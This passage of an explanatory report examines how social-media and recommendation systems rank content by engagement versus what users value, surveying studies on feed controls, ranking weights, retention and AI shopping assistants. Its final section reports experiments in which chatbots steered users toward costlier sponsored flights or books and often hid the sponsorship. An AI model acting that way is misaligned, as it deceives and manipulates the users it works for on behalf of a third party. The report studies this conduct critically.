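The tie-breaking method may also matter a great deal. An average score of about 0.5 means people said yes to at least half the posts, so many posts must have tied for the ten places. The main version broke ties at random. When the researchers instead broke them in favour of posts without hostility, the feed contained much less hostility and didn't increase people's exposure to their own side. A platform might be able to do the same without overriding anyone's answers, since a tie-break only chooses between posts the person rated equally.

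### From Twitter to X

The audit describes Twitter's ranking in early 2023. X's newer code still ranks by predicted engagement, but we can't assume it favours angry posts to the same degree.

In a more recent study, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, Jahanbakhsh, Robertson and colleagues (2026) reordered participants' own X feeds according to values such as caring, achievement and novelty. They ran two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, and used a language model to identify which values each post expressed. In the first experiment, participants' priorities came from a questionnaire. In the second, participants adjusted their priorities directly and watched the feed change.

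Participants then saw the new feed and X's usual one side by side, without labels, and tried to pick out the one based on their values. They generally could, though it was harder when they combined several values. Across 188 reordered feeds, the average correlation with X's order was only 0.06, which means the two feeds put a pair of posts in the same order about 53% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

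So X's ranking did little to prioritise the values people had chosen. But people can recognise a feed without preferring it, and the comparison with X's order doesn't show whether X still promotes more hostility than a chronological feed would. Answering that would require repeating the 2023 audit.

### What young adults chose for somebody else

Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) surveyed Americans aged 18 to 24 for *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*. Participants had one minute to scroll through eight real Facebook posts and react naturally. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to what they would like in an ideal feed. They gave more coins to posts from high-quality sources but didn't engage with such posts more.

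Kim and colleagues counted a person as having a gap between stated and revealed preferences if they gave a low-quality type of post no more than one coin and then engaged with it. They interviewed only people who met this test, and analysed 20 interviews. The test isn't demanding, because someone who liked all eight posts equally and spread their ten coins as evenly as possible would still give six of them only one coin each. The study can therefore show how people explain such a gap, but not how common it is.

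In the interviews, each participant chose an imaginary user, such as a young conservative or a liberal activist, and built a news feed for them from 15 posts. The researchers compared these feeds with one that ranked the same posts by their engagement on Facebook. The participants put more trustworthy sources at the top, and most were happier with their own feeds. Their rankings resembled the engagement ranking less than random ones did.

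These feeds contained about as much political variety as the engagement feed, which seems to contradict the warning from the Twitter audit, but the tasks were very different. The Twitter users judged posts for themselves, while the young adults decided what somebody else ought to see, and Kim and colleagues had deliberately given them a politically balanced set. People may want variety more for others than for themselves.

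Four of the 20 built feeds much like the engagement ranking. Two did so on purpose, because they were thinking like a company that wants to keep its users. The other two wanted a trustworthy feed but didn't know which news sources were reliable. Users like them would have the same problem on a platform that asked people to choose their sources.

### Feeds built from an interview

People can also find it hard to describe what they want. Popowski, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Feed Elicitation*, tested whether an interview helps. They asked 400 people to write a description of a feed they would like, such as one for sports news. Half then answered interview questions from a language model, first about the feed's purpose, then about topics, and finally about qualities such as tone. The other half got written advice to consider the same things and wrote a second description on their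 own.

A language model turned each description into a feed by filtering and ranking posts from Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders build feeds. Participants saw the feeds from their first and second descriptions side by side, in random order, and rated twenty posts from each.

| Second description based on | Preferred the second feed | No preference | Preferred the first feed |
|---|---|---|---|
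| Interview | 48% | 23% | 29% |
| Written advice | 33% | 37% | 28% |

Participants liked 56% of the posts in the feeds based on their interviews and 50% of those in the feeds based on their first descriptions. The interview helped most when people had left out something important. One person asked for sports scores and trade rumours, and got a feed full of the wrong kind of football. The interviewer asked which leagues they cared about, and the next feed covered those.

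The 48% comes from a comparison with a feed based on the user's own first description, not with engagement ranking, so the experiment compares two ways of asking. It suggests that a platform will often misunderstand a user who types a sentence or two into a box, and that general advice about what to write does little to help.

More detail could also make a feed worse. Some people found the interview feed repetitive. One person asked for *Star Wars* posts and got a feed with fewer of them, because few met all the extra conditions. The interview also seems to have made people harder to please, since those who had been through it gave lower ratings even to the feed from their first description.

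Popowski and colleagues measured satisfaction in a single session, so participants might have tired of the feeds within a week. Participants may also have guessed which feed came from the interview. The interviewer may have influenced what they wanted, because they often adopted its suggestions, sometimes word for word.

### The controls platforms offer

Platforms are starting to let people ask for what they want to see. Since October 2026, Facebook users have been able to add or remove interests by typing to a chatbot (Hutchinson, 2026, *Facebook adds plain language algorithm controls*). *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports that a language model interprets what people write and that their recommendations can change within the same session. On Threads, also owned by Meta, people can address the algorithm in a public post.

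Instagram has a panel where users add or remove topics. When the panel opened to all American users, they could also watch sample videos for each topic, according to RTTNews' *Instagram Rolls Out New "Your Algorithm" Controls For U.S. Reels Users*. TikTok offers topic settings and keyword filters, but says its topic settings don't remove a subject entirely.

Simpler controls apply to one video at a time. Facebook users can tap "Not Interested" on a short video or save one they like. Meta's *Finding and Sharing Reels on Facebook Just Got Easier and More Fun* (2025) says that tailoring recommendations to the videos people save has increased watch time. People may well have enjoyed the result, but a control that raises watch time may not help somebody who wants to watch less.

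Some of these controls have only a temporary effect. In a statement quoted by Social Media Today, Meta said that choosing "Show Less" would "temporarily decrease" a video's ranking score, and that "Show More" would temporarily increase it.

### When behaviour contradicts an instruction

Trattner, who studies news recommendation, describes somebody who spends two weeks reading about a serious illness because a friend is having tests. The results are reassuring and the reader moves on, but the feed may keep showing articles about the illness. Telling the feed to stop should fix this. But if the reader later opens another article about the illness, it is unclear whether the feed should keep following the instruction or treat the click as renewed interest.

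Meta combines users' instructions with its existing signals, so a user's later behaviour could gradually cancel a request. Suppose a platform rates a user's interest in disaster videos at 80 out of 100, then lowers the rating to 30 when the user asks to see fewer. If every disaster video the user finishes adds 10 points, five videos bring the rating back to 80, although the user never withdrew the request. These numbers are invented, and Meta may give instructions more weight.

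The viewing records don't show whether the user changed their mind or just found the videos hard to resist. If the platform wrongly keeps following the instruction, the user misses some videos they could still find by searching, but if it wrongly drops the instruction, the user loses the protection they asked for. This is a good reason for the platform to follow the instruction until the user deliberately changes it.

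Trattner similarly proposes that a platform should make clear whether it is showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month or excluding it until further notice. A pause or exclusion should last for its stated time, while "show less" could adapt to the user's later behaviour. Auditors could check whether an excluded topic comes back early.

EU law doesn't go that far. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to explain the main factors in their recommendations and how users can influence them. The largest platforms must also offer an option that doesn't rely on profiling. Voluntary EU guidelines on protecting children come closer to Trattner's rule, since they recommend that users' feedback have swift, direct and lasting effects.

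### Teaching an algorithm by refusing

Without a reliable control, a user can still try to train the algorithm by ignoring what they don't want. In *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences*, Shirali (2025) works out when this is worth the effort. As in the two-selves model, the user's rational self decides whether to engage and their impulsive self determines for how long. The algorithm optimises only for engagement.

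One of Shirali's examples is a person who wants calm music while they work but is also a fan of a singer whose songs distract them. To add invented numbers, suppose a calm recommendation is worth 10 to the listener and keeps them listening for 5 songs, while a recommendation of the singer is worth 8 but keeps them listening for 10. If the listener accepts everything, the algorithm will keep recommending the singer.

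To change this, the listener has to make the singer less profitable than calm music. They must accept the singer less often than

songs played after a calm recommendation / songs played after the singer = 5/10

or less than half the time. The simplest approach is to refuse every time. In the model, a single refusal is enough to reveal what kind of user this is, because people who really prefer the singer never refuse. The listener loses 8 now and gets 10 instead of 8 from every later recommendation. Over 30 recommendations, refusing the first yields 290, while accepting the singer every time yields 240.

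Someone who thinks only about the next song will still accept the singer. If γ is the listener's discount factor from one recommendation to the next, refusing pays when γ × 10 is more than 8. Shirali expresses this as a horizon, 1/(1 − γ), which is roughly how many recommendations ahead the user takes into account:

horizon > value of the better item / (value of the better item − value of the tempting item)

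Here the horizon must be longer than 10/(10 − 8), or 5 recommendations. If the singer were worth 5, it would have to be longer than 2, and if the singer were worth 9, longer than 10. The effort is therefore worthwhile when the better item is much better, or when the user expects to use the service for a long time and takes that into account. A user whose horizon is too short ends up doing what suits the algorithm.

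If enough other users share the listener's taste and would refuse the singer, the algorithm recommends calm music from the start, and nobody has to give anything up. The condition above applies when the algorithm's default suits other people.

Shirali then adds a button that lets the user signal disinterest with some effort, such as an extra click. Suppose the click reduces the value to the listener by 1. The listener can now press the button and still accept the singer almost half the time, which is worth about 3 on average after subtracting the click, compared with 0 for refusing outright.

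| Value of the tempting item | Horizon needed without the button | Horizon needed with the button |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 1.7 |
| 8 | 5 | 3.5 |
| 9 | 10 | 6.5 |

Real algorithms probably need more than one refusal. Extending the same calculation to three refusals raises the horizon that the listener in the first example would need from 5 to about 14. A "Show Less" button whose effect fades would also add to the burden, because people would have to keep pressing it. The model also assumes that users know what each item is worth to them and that the algorithm has accurate information about how each type of user behaves.

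In the model, the button works only if the user also accepts the tempting item less than half the time. If they press it and then listen to the singer anyway, the singer is still more profitable, and an algorithm that maximises only engagement will keep recommending the singer. The button wouldn't help people who can't resist the singer unless the platform treated their instruction as binding.

### Objections to stated preferences

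One objection is that people give answers that make them look good. They may ask for science and serious news because they would be embarrassed to ask for celebrity gossip. The young adults' feeds provide some support, since 11 of the 20 participants mentioned accuracy as a value and only five mentioned entertainment. Kim and colleagues had asked participants to choose for an imaginary person partly to avoid flattering answers, but choosing for someone else may have encouraged them to act like responsible editors.

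The Twitter users seem to have been franker. Nearly half said they used the site mainly for entertainment, compared with 36% who used it mainly to stay informed. They also approved of enough attacks on their political opponents to keep these about as common as in the engagement feed, which people trying to seem fair-minded would be unlikely to do. People also have less reason to give flattering answers when those answers shape their feed, since someone who falsely claims to love documentaries will be shown a lot of them.

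Another objection is that few people will answer. Milli and colleagues note that platforms rarely observe stated preferences but record behaviour all the time. Nobody would answer a question about every post, and the people in these studies were paid for their time. Those who do answer may also differ from those who don't, so collecting more answers from similar people wouldn't solve the problem.

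Platforms can reduce the work for users by asking about the whole feed instead of each post. They can also use survey answers as one input to a score used for everyone. Participants in the interview experiment reported little frustration, and less than those who had to write a second description alone. But, as Trattner points out, people who never open the settings still need safe defaults.

The most serious objection is that people ask for things and then don't choose them. A user may request long articles and skip every one. Some people who disliked their interview feeds had received roughly what they asked for. Defenders of engagement ranking can reasonably say that such a request was only a wish, and that a feed of unread articles is useless.

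But skipping an article doesn't prove that the request was insincere. The user may have been tired, or a more tempting video may have come next. People can also be wrong about what they will like, which is a reason to ask them again after they have seen the results. The Twitter users judged actual posts, and the people in the interview experiment compared two finished feeds, so their answers are better evidence than requests for content they hadn't yet seen. A platform could similarly let users try the feed they asked for alongside the old one for a few weeks, then ask which they want to keep.

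## Building a ranking objective closer to user value

Users can compare two feeds and say which is better, but the platform has to build both feeds first, and it must score far more posts than people will ever judge. Designers can estimate true valuation from data the platform records in several ways, but each method fixes only some of the flaws in the argument for ranking by engagement.

### Changing the weights

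The simplest change is to alter the weights in the usual weighted score. When Twitter published parts of its ranking code in 2023, a like was worth half a retweet and a reply 27 retweets, according to *What Can We Learn from Twitter's Open Source Algorithm* from NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics. The weight on replies can decide the order of two posts, as the weight on reshares did in the earlier example. These figures are also invented.

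| Post | Like | Retweet | Reply | Score if a reply counts 27 | Score if a reply counts 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph of a comet | 10% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.097 | 0.071 |
| Insult aimed at a politician | 2% | 0.5% | 1% | 0.285 | 0.025 |

Neither set of weights is obviously right. People reply to posts they love and to posts that infuriate them, so the weight on replies reflects a guess about which is more common. Twitter's formula also gave a high weight to the chance that a user would mark a post as unwanted, and it seems to have ignored how long people paused over a post. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter Showed Us Its Algorithm. What Does It Tell Us?* approves of both choices, because people often stop to look at things they wouldn't choose to see.

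A company can easily change the weights in its ranking objective, but the new weights bring the ranking closer to what users value only if the company has some evidence about what each user action means.

### Inferring value from complaints

Milli, Belli and Hardt propose to get that evidence from the platform's own records. They treat value as a hidden variable V, which is 1 if the user values an item and 0 if not, and rank items by

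P(V = 1 | everything the user did)

Nobody observes V, so the method needs an anchor, which is one action whose meaning the designer can trust. For Twitter's notifications, Milli, Belli and Hardt chose the "See less often" button and assumed that nobody presses it on a notification they value. A like would have been a worse anchor, because people also like posts to bookmark them or to end a conversation.

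The method also uses two sets of notifications, one that Twitter sent at random and one that its algorithm chose. Milli, Belli and Hardt assume that the random notifications have no value to recipients and that half of the chosen ones are valuable. In an invented example, people click on 6% of random notifications and 10% of chosen ones.

1. Of 100,000 chosen notifications, 50,000 are worthless. People click on 6% of these, which makes 3,000 clicks.
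2. There are 10,000 clicks in total, so the other 7,000 were on valuable notifications. A click therefore implies a 70% chance of value.
3. After clicking, 300 people press "See less often". They must all be among the 3,000 who were disappointed, so one disappointed person in ten complains.
4. Of 1,000 people who click and then retweet, five complain. If one in ten complains, about 50 were disappointed, so a retweet implies a 95% chance of value.

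A button that few people press can thus help to interpret all the other actions. The real model, which used three days of data from millions of users, produced these estimates:

| Action | Inferred chance that the user valued the notification |
|---|---|
| Clicking on it inside the app | 65% |
| Opening it from the phone's home screen | 69% |
| Watching a video | 77% |
| Clicking on a link | 84% |
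| Replying | 93% |
| Staying on the post for over 12 seconds | 95% |

The model can also account for combinations of actions, which fixed weights can't. A long session implied a 91% chance of value if the notification had brought the user into the app, but only 64% if they were already there.

An earlier version of the model estimated that a notification had only a 32% chance of being valuable to a user who clicked on it, less than the 50% assumed before seeing any behaviour. People often click on a notification to find out what it is and only then ask to see fewer like it. The earlier version didn't account for this link, so it treated clicks as evidence against value.

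This method addresses the first premise, that people engage with what is worth most to them, by counting a click only as far as it is evidence of value. But it attributes the extra clicks on notifications chosen by Twitter's algorithm to their value. If the algorithm had learned to pick misleading headlines, those would get extra clicks too, and the method would count them as valuable. Milli, Belli and Hardt acknowledge this problem. The method also doesn't address the third premise, because V records only whether someone valued an item, not how much.

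Milli, Belli and Hardt report no engagement figures because a measure of value should differ from engagement. They instead check whether the model's inferences make sense, and suggest comparing its estimates with survey answers and watching whether more users complain or leave once a platform adopts the model. The main difficulty for a company may be that it would have to send some people random notifications and then defend a ranking that might fail its usual tests.

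### How far to trust each signal

Milli, Pierson and Garg (2023), in *Choosing the Right Weights*, keep the weighted sum and work out what the weights should be. They describe each action by three properties. Value-faithfulness is how much more often a user takes the action on a better item than on a worse one. Variance is how uncertain the platform's prediction of the action is. Strategy-robustness is how hard it is for creators to inflate its count.

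In their model, two items compete for first place, and the user does best with the weights that are most likely to put the better item first. These are

weight on an action ∝ value-faithfulness / variance

Suppose saving an item has a value-faithfulness of 0.6 and clicking on it 0.3. Few people save things, so predictions of saves have a variance of 0.3, compared with 0.05 for clicks. The formula gives saves a weight of 2 and clicks a weight of 6.

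| Ranking based on | Chance that the better item comes first |
|---|---|
| Saves only | 78% |
| Clicks only | 83% |
| Both, weighted by value-faithfulness | 83% |
| Both, weighted by value-faithfulness / variance | 89% |

Clicks get three times the weight of saves, although they are only half as faithful to user value, because they can be predicted more accurately. This is a good reason for platforms to keep using clicks. It is also a reason to collect more data on saves and other faithful signals, since their weight rises as predictions of them improve.

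Creators can respond to the weights, for example by writing clickbait titles. In the model, both creators put the same effort into this, so the order of the items stays the same. The best weights for users therefore don't depend on how easily creators can game each action. But creators would be better off if the platform favoured actions that are hard to fake, because they would waste less effort.

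The conclusion about users depends on the assumption that gaming leaves the items themselves unchanged, but real creators also change what they make. European political parties felt that a change to Facebook's algorithm had forced them to be more negative, according to leaked company documents quoted by Milli, Pierson and Garg. If gaming makes posts worse, users also benefit from signals that are hard to game.

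To test the formula, Milli, Pierson and Garg used data on about 70 million web links shared on Facebook. They counted a "love" reaction as one unit of value and valued the other five reactions by how closely they correlated with it. They then used the weights from each month of 2017 to rank the next month's most viewed links. Their formula produced more total value than weights based on value-faithfulness alone, and more than Facebook's actual weights, which counted each reaction other than a like as five likes. The links it ranked highest also included less misinformation and came from better sources.

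The result about value depends on the assumption that love reactions measure value. The fall in misinformation is better evidence, because independent fact-checkers had judged the links and the formula didn't use their verdicts. However, no users saw the new rankings, which would have been the same for every user.

Like the hidden-value method, this approach addresses the first premise. It takes few resources to run, but the company must start with a trustworthy measure of value and may lose some of the activity that its old weights encouraged.

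### Rewarding people who come back

Platforms could also judge a ranking by retention. Opening an app is usually a more deliberate choice than watching the next video, and a company can't earn anything from people who have left. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports on a workshop that included staff from seven large platforms. The companies used retention as a goal for whole teams, but their ranking formulas still relied mainly on predicted engagement, and tests of new features typically ran for only one or two weeks.

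Ranking by engagement brings people back more than chronological order does. When Facebook and Instagram gave some users a roughly chronological feed in 2020, the time they spent fell by 20% on Facebook and 10% on Instagram over three months. Twitter users whose feeds had stayed chronological since 2016 saw about 38% fewer posts a day. These comparisons slightly overstate the effect of ranking by engagement, because the platforms' normal rankings also include measures of quality.

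Adding quality to the score can raise retention further, though a short test may suggest the opposite. Facebook removed some of its quality measures, including those against clickbait, for a random group of users. After a month, these users were seeing about 0.4% more posts, but after two years they were less active than other users. When YouTube demoted videos it classed as trashy or tabloid-style, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks, but by three months it was higher than in the comparison group.

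The weights that maximise retention are hard to find. A company can't run a long experiment on every possible combination, and its ordinary records are misleading. People who comment a lot may return more often because they were already keen users, in which case persuading others to comment would do little for retention. However, workshop participants generally found that actions requiring effort or intent, such as writing a long comment or bookmarking a post, were better signs that someone would return.

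Pinterest has tried a more specific target by ranking for whether people go back to something they saved. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports that this raised clicks on revisited items by 0.95% to 1.42% in a two-month test with about 12 million users in each group. Going back to a saved recipe is good evidence that it was useful, whereas people reopen the app for many reasons.

Optimising for retention mainly addresses the second premise, because it makes a company count the customers it loses as well as the minutes it gains. It also helps with the fourth premise, to the extent that people think before they open an app. However, it makes testing slower and sometimes lowers engagement for months.

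But people can return out of habit. The experiment that paid people to use their phones less suggested that use today leads to more use later. A feed that builds a habit can therefore score well on retention without being worth more to users. Even someone with no bad habits will keep returning as long as each visit is worth something. In the earlier example of two feeds, the user would return to both, although a visit was worth 14 on one and only 2 on the other.

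### Putting survey answers into the score

A platform can ask a random sample of users about particular posts, train a model to predict the answers and add the predictions to everyone's ranking. Five of the seven platforms at the workshop already did this. Participants said that some of these predictions correlated with long-term retention, but in 2024 Cunningham and colleagues knew of no clear public evidence that using these predictions in ranking improved retention.

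PPC Land's *Meta shifts Facebook Reels beyond engagement metrics with new user survey model* (2026) reports that Facebook asks people who watch its short videos, "How well does this video match your interests?", and has them answer on a five-point scale. Meta's *Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback* (2026) reports that a model trained on the answers raised engagement, retention and satisfaction. According to Social Media Today, Meta puts the match between its recommendations and users' true interests at over 70%, up from 48.3% before the surveys. The survey question doesn't measure whether people thought watching the video was a good use of their time.

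Another short-video platform built questionnaire answers into its ranking and tested the change for a week on 5.1% of its traffic. *Towards End-to-End Alignment of User Satisfaction via Questionnaire in Video Recommendation* (2026) reports that retention, watch time and time in the app all rose. *DrEM* (2026) describes a later refinement that makes the ranking less sensitive to errors in its predictions. Adding it to the questionnaire-based system raised seven-day retention by 0.020% and time in the app by 0.124%. These gains could come from better videos or from videos that are harder to stop watching, and a week is too short to reveal an effect like the one Facebook saw after two years.

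Surveys are the most direct way to fix the fourth premise, because people can say that they didn't want something they watched. They could also help with the third, if the scale recorded how much people cared. In practice, people rarely give anything but a four or a five out of five, which is why YouTube once offered a scale that ran from "not good" to "absolutely outstanding".

The predictions are also weak. One platform found a correlation of about 0.2 between predicted and actual answers, so its model explained only about 4% of the variation. Wording matters too, since people may answer differently when asked whether they like a post than when asked whether it is good for the world. Questions about general satisfaction or well-being don't require people to judge single posts, but ranking changes rarely move the answers enough for a company to detect.

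The score can also take user controls into account. *CLEAR* (2026) reports that on Instagram, demoting items similar to an interest a user had suppressed made that interest 24% less likely to reappear after four weeks.

### When users who leave don't return

A company that cares about retention still has to decide how much revenue to give up to keep its users happy. Calvano, Haghtalab and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic Content Selection and the Impact of User Disengagement*, model this decision. Each item earns the platform some revenue and raises or lowers the user's satisfaction. The more satisfied users are, the more likely they are to keep using the app. The model also includes friction, which can make users who have stopped less likely to start again.

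In one example, an enthusiastic user has a 99% chance of using the app in the next period, a moderately happy user has a 60% chance, and an unhappy user quits. Each period counts 10% less than the one before. An ordinary item earns one unit of revenue and leaves satisfaction unchanged. The platform can gain a unit of revenue by lowering the user's satisfaction by one unit, or give up a unit of revenue to raise it by one.

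To complete the example with invented numbers, suppose a moderately happy user needs 4 more units of satisfaction to become enthusiastic, and any annoyance would make them quit. The platform can either provide those 4 units by taking a loss of 3 on the first item, or earn 5 at once and lose the user. The table gives its total revenue.

| Strategy | Lapsed users return as easily as others stay | Lapsed users never return |
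|---|---|---|
| Keep the user moderately happy | 6.4 | 2.2 |
| Take a loss to make the user enthusiastic | 5.9 | 5.2 |
| Earn 5 at once and lose the user | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The platform does best by keeping the user moderately happy if lapsed users return easily, and by making the user enthusiastic if they never return. Going from the first case to the second lowers the platform's revenue from 6.4 to 5.2 but raises use of the app, discounted in the same way, from 6.4 to 9.2.

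Friction gives the platform more reason to please users only when people already use the app a lot. In the example, friction raises the platform's benefit from an enthusiastic user, before subtracting the cost of pleasing them, from 3.5 to 7.0. If the chances of continued use were 20% and 40% instead of 60% and 99%, friction would reduce that benefit from 1.8 to 0.3, giving the platform less reason to please users.

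The second premise needs qualifying because, in the model, what is best for the company also depends on how easily it can get people back. Calvano and colleagues point out that push notifications make this easier. A company that is good at luring people back may therefore have less reason to keep them happy. A team that has to raise retention might also find that sending more reminders takes less work than improving the feed. Few companies would choose to add friction, since it costs them money.

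The model leaves out habit and assumes that people use an app more only when it has satisfied them, so it can't show whether a retention target would work for a moreish feed.

### What the recommendation itself caused

All these methods learn from what users did, which depends partly on what the platform showed them. Recommendations account for about 80% of the 97 billion hours that people watched on Netflix in the first half of 2026, according to *Recommendation Quality and the Concentration of Consumption*. But viewing wouldn't fall by 80% if the recommendations were useless, because people would often find something else to watch, or find the same thing another way. Zielnicki and colleagues estimate that random recommendations would reduce the chance that a subscriber watches something on a given day by 16%, and that a basic version of the approach Netflix used ten years earlier would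 reduce it by 4%.

Netflix varies its recommendations slightly at random, which allowed Zielnicki and colleagues to separate subscribers' tastes from the effect of a recommendation. They compared people who got a recommendation for a title with average subscribers who didn't. Of the difference in viewing, 51.3% came from Netflix picking people who were more likely to watch the title anyway. Another 6.8% was the effect a recommendation would have on anybody, and 41.9% was the extra effect it had on the people Netflix picked.

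As a rough illustration, suppose the average subscriber has a 1 in 1,000 chance of watching a title on a given day, and recommending it triples this to 3 in 1,000, the average effect in the study. Given the percentages above, the subscribers Netflix recommends it to would have a chance of about 16 in 1,000 without the recommendation and 30 in 1,000 with it. For every 1,000 of these subscribers, simply counting views would attribute all 30 to the recommendation, although it caused only about 14.

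*Beyond Raw Engagement* (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes how Netflix corrects for this when it evaluates individual titles and rows on its homepage. One correction gives more weight to views from people who were unlikely to be shown the item. Suppose 1,000 subscribers are keen on a film and 1,000 others are much less interested. Netflix shows the film to 900 of the keen subscribers, and 450 watch it. It shows the film to 100 of the others, and five watch it. The raw viewing rate is 45.5%. Dividing each group's views by its chance of being shown the film gives 450/0.9 + 5/0.1, or an estimated 550 views if all 2,000 had been shown it, a rate of 27.5%.

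A more demanding measure asks how much engagement would disappear if Netflix removed the item and showed its next-best alternative. Guo and colleagues calculate this as

incremental engagement = irreplaceability × universality

where irreplaceability is the engagement an item adds when it is eligible for someone's page, and universality is how often it is eligible. A niche row that adds 4 points on 5% of pages scores 0.2, while a broad row that adds 0.5 points on 80% of pages scores 0.4. The broad row contributes more overall, but the niche row matters eight times as much on the pages where it can appear. When Netflix actually removed rows in 11 experiments, the estimates explained 82% of the variation in the results.

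Correcting the training data can also help. *ConAlign* (2026) reports that when the Chinese video app Kuaishou did this, daily users rose by 0.069% and people engaged with a wider range of subjects.

These corrections improve the evidence for the first premise, since an item no longer looks valuable just because it was at the top of the page. They don't help with the fourth premise, because the celebrity clips that kept people watching after 1 a.m. would score well on incremental engagement too. The company also has to show some people items other than its best guess, a drawback this method shares with the exploring policy for niche items.

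Extra viewing may also be worth less than usual. In the 2026 Netflix study, better recommendations led people to watch 1.3% more titles for at least half an hour, but the share of plays that lasted that long fell slightly, as did the share of positive ratings. People seem to have added titles they liked a little less and would otherwise have skipped. The average title was still about as good a match as before.

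### Finding what users underrate

To know what a recommendation would change, a platform has to know what the user would choose without it. Aridor and colleagues collected data on this by asking users of MovieLens, a film rating site, about films they hadn't seen. From March 2023 to May 2024, the site showed each user eight films in the second row of its homepage. Users who hadn't seen a film could say what rating they expected to give it, from 0.5 to 5, and how sure they were.

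Suppose a user's expectations are as follows, and a recommendation raises the expected rating of a film by 1.5 points.

| Film | Expected rating | Expected rating if recommended | Rating after watching |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 5 | 4 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| C | 2 | 3.5 | 5 |

Film A's expected rating is capped at 5, the top of the scale. The user would watch A anyway, so recommending it changes nothing. Recommending C, the film they would like best, doesn't change their choice either, because they would still expect to like A more. B is the right film to recommend because the recommendation persuades them to watch it, and they like it half a point more than they would have liked A.

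A system that predicts only final ratings would recommend C, and one that predicts what the user will watch would recommend A. To choose B, a platform needs to know what people expect, how expectations affect choices and how recommendations change expectations. MovieLens therefore asked users about films it might recommend as well as randomly chosen ones. The answers about certainty also help, because someone who avoids westerns may dislike them or may not know that they would enjoy them.

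This addresses the first premise, that people choose badly because they lack information, much like promoting hotels that are better than they look. It can't predict whether someone will regret staying up to watch B. A company that earns money from clicks could also use the same data against its users, by looking for films they expect to enjoy more than they will.

Asking users what they expect of films takes up homepage space and tries their patience. MovieLens began by asking about roughly 10,000 films and cut the number to about 1,100 after four months, when it had a better idea of how many people would respond. This gave it more answers about each film but less information about obscure ones, which people are especially likely to misjudge. The people who answered were also not representative of all users, so a platform that relied on their expectations could misjudge what everyone else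 already knows.

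## AI assistants that recommend and book for the user

Travellers who use an AI assistant volunteer much of what a recommender needs to know, whereas MovieLens had to interrupt people to find out what they expected of a film. A traveller might ask for a quiet room near the station for under £150, and the assistant can then search, compare hotels and book one. If the assistant works only for the traveller, it could make the booking site's ranking almost irrelevant. But it still needs some standard for choosing between hotels, and the company that runs it still has to earn money.

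### What an assistant could improve

People miss good hotels partly because looking takes effort, just as the user in the earlier example bought an item worth 70 and never opened the one worth 95. An assistant can open every page with almost no effort, so it would find the better item wherever the site had placed it.

This works only if the assistant accurately estimates what each item is worth to the user. Suppose it scores the item worth 70 at 100 because of a label the user doesn't care about, and buys it. The user is no better off than before and has seen none of the alternatives.

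### Who pays for the assistant

Hotel D in the earlier table pays £35 more commission than hotel C but is worth £50 less to the average guest. An assistant that earns only its users' subscription fees has no direct reason to recommend D, but one that collects the commission does. An assistant run by the booking site has the same incentive, and the site also decides which hotels the assistant can consider.

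ChatGPT has more than a billion weekly users and sells both subscriptions and advertising. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a test of adverts on the free plan and the $8-a-month Go plan, and said the more expensive plans would have none. OpenAI says free users can opt out of adverts if they accept fewer messages a day.

By late August, adverts were earning OpenAI money at a rate of $1 billion a year, alongside subscriptions, business products and developers' fees, according to its *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) puts the rate in early December at $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holiday period. The December rate follows the Cyber Monday shopping peak, so it may not last.

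OpenAI says that it labels adverts in ChatGPT, keeps them separate from the answers, and never lets them influence what the answers say. A language model reads the conversation to work out what the user wants, and an auction helps decide which advert appears (Osmundson, *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads*, 2026). The advert system runs separately from the one that writes the reply, according to EconoTimes (*OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System*, 2026).

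If OpenAI keeps to this separation, it removes the most obvious conflict of interest. A subtler one remains. Most advertising campaigns on ChatGPT now bid for clicks or for outcomes such as sales, and a traveller whose question has been fully answered has less reason to click on the advert below. Nothing in OpenAI's account suggests that it makes answers less complete for this reason, but outsiders would find it hard to tell if it did.

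*ChatGPT Can't Sell (And That's Probably a Good Thing)* (2026) proposes separating advice from sales more clearly. A general assistant would compare brands for the buyer, and a merchant that wanted to sell through AI would run its own agent, openly labelled as a salesperson. Travellers already understand this arrangement from dealing with human advisers and sales staff.

### What happens when sponsors influence the advice

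In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested what models do without such a separation. They had 23 models act as a flight-booking assistant, with company instructions suggesting that it favour certain airlines. When the user asked for a recommendation, 18 of the models recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time, although it cost almost twice as much as the alternative. Among the newer models, the rate ranged from 28% for Claude 4.5 Opus to 83% for Grok 4.1 Fast.

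The models recommended the expensive flight to 64% of users who seemed well off and 49% of those who seemed poor. In another test, the user asked to book a particular flight and the models could mention a sponsored one. They stated no false facts about either flight, but when they mentioned the sponsored flight, they did not disclose the sponsorship about 65% of the time.

These results show how readily models follow a company's suggestion at the user's expense. They don't show that any live product gives such instructions, and the newest models in the test are about a year old. Users may have a simple defence. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) repeated the experiments with twelve models, and a user instruction of about thirty tokens, or word fragments, removed the preference for sponsors in all of them. The paper excludes harmful sponsored products, such as predatory loans, from this finding.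 The defence also depends on users suspecting that they need it.

People seem bad at noticing commercial persuasion. In *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026) asked 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose one to keep. The researchers randomly designated a fifth of the books as sponsored, so these were no better than the others on average.

| How participants shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
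|---|---|
| Search, with sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot, with sponsored books first and neutral descriptions | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade, with a warning and "Sponsored" labels | 55.5% |
| Chatbot told to persuade without being noticed | 40.7% |

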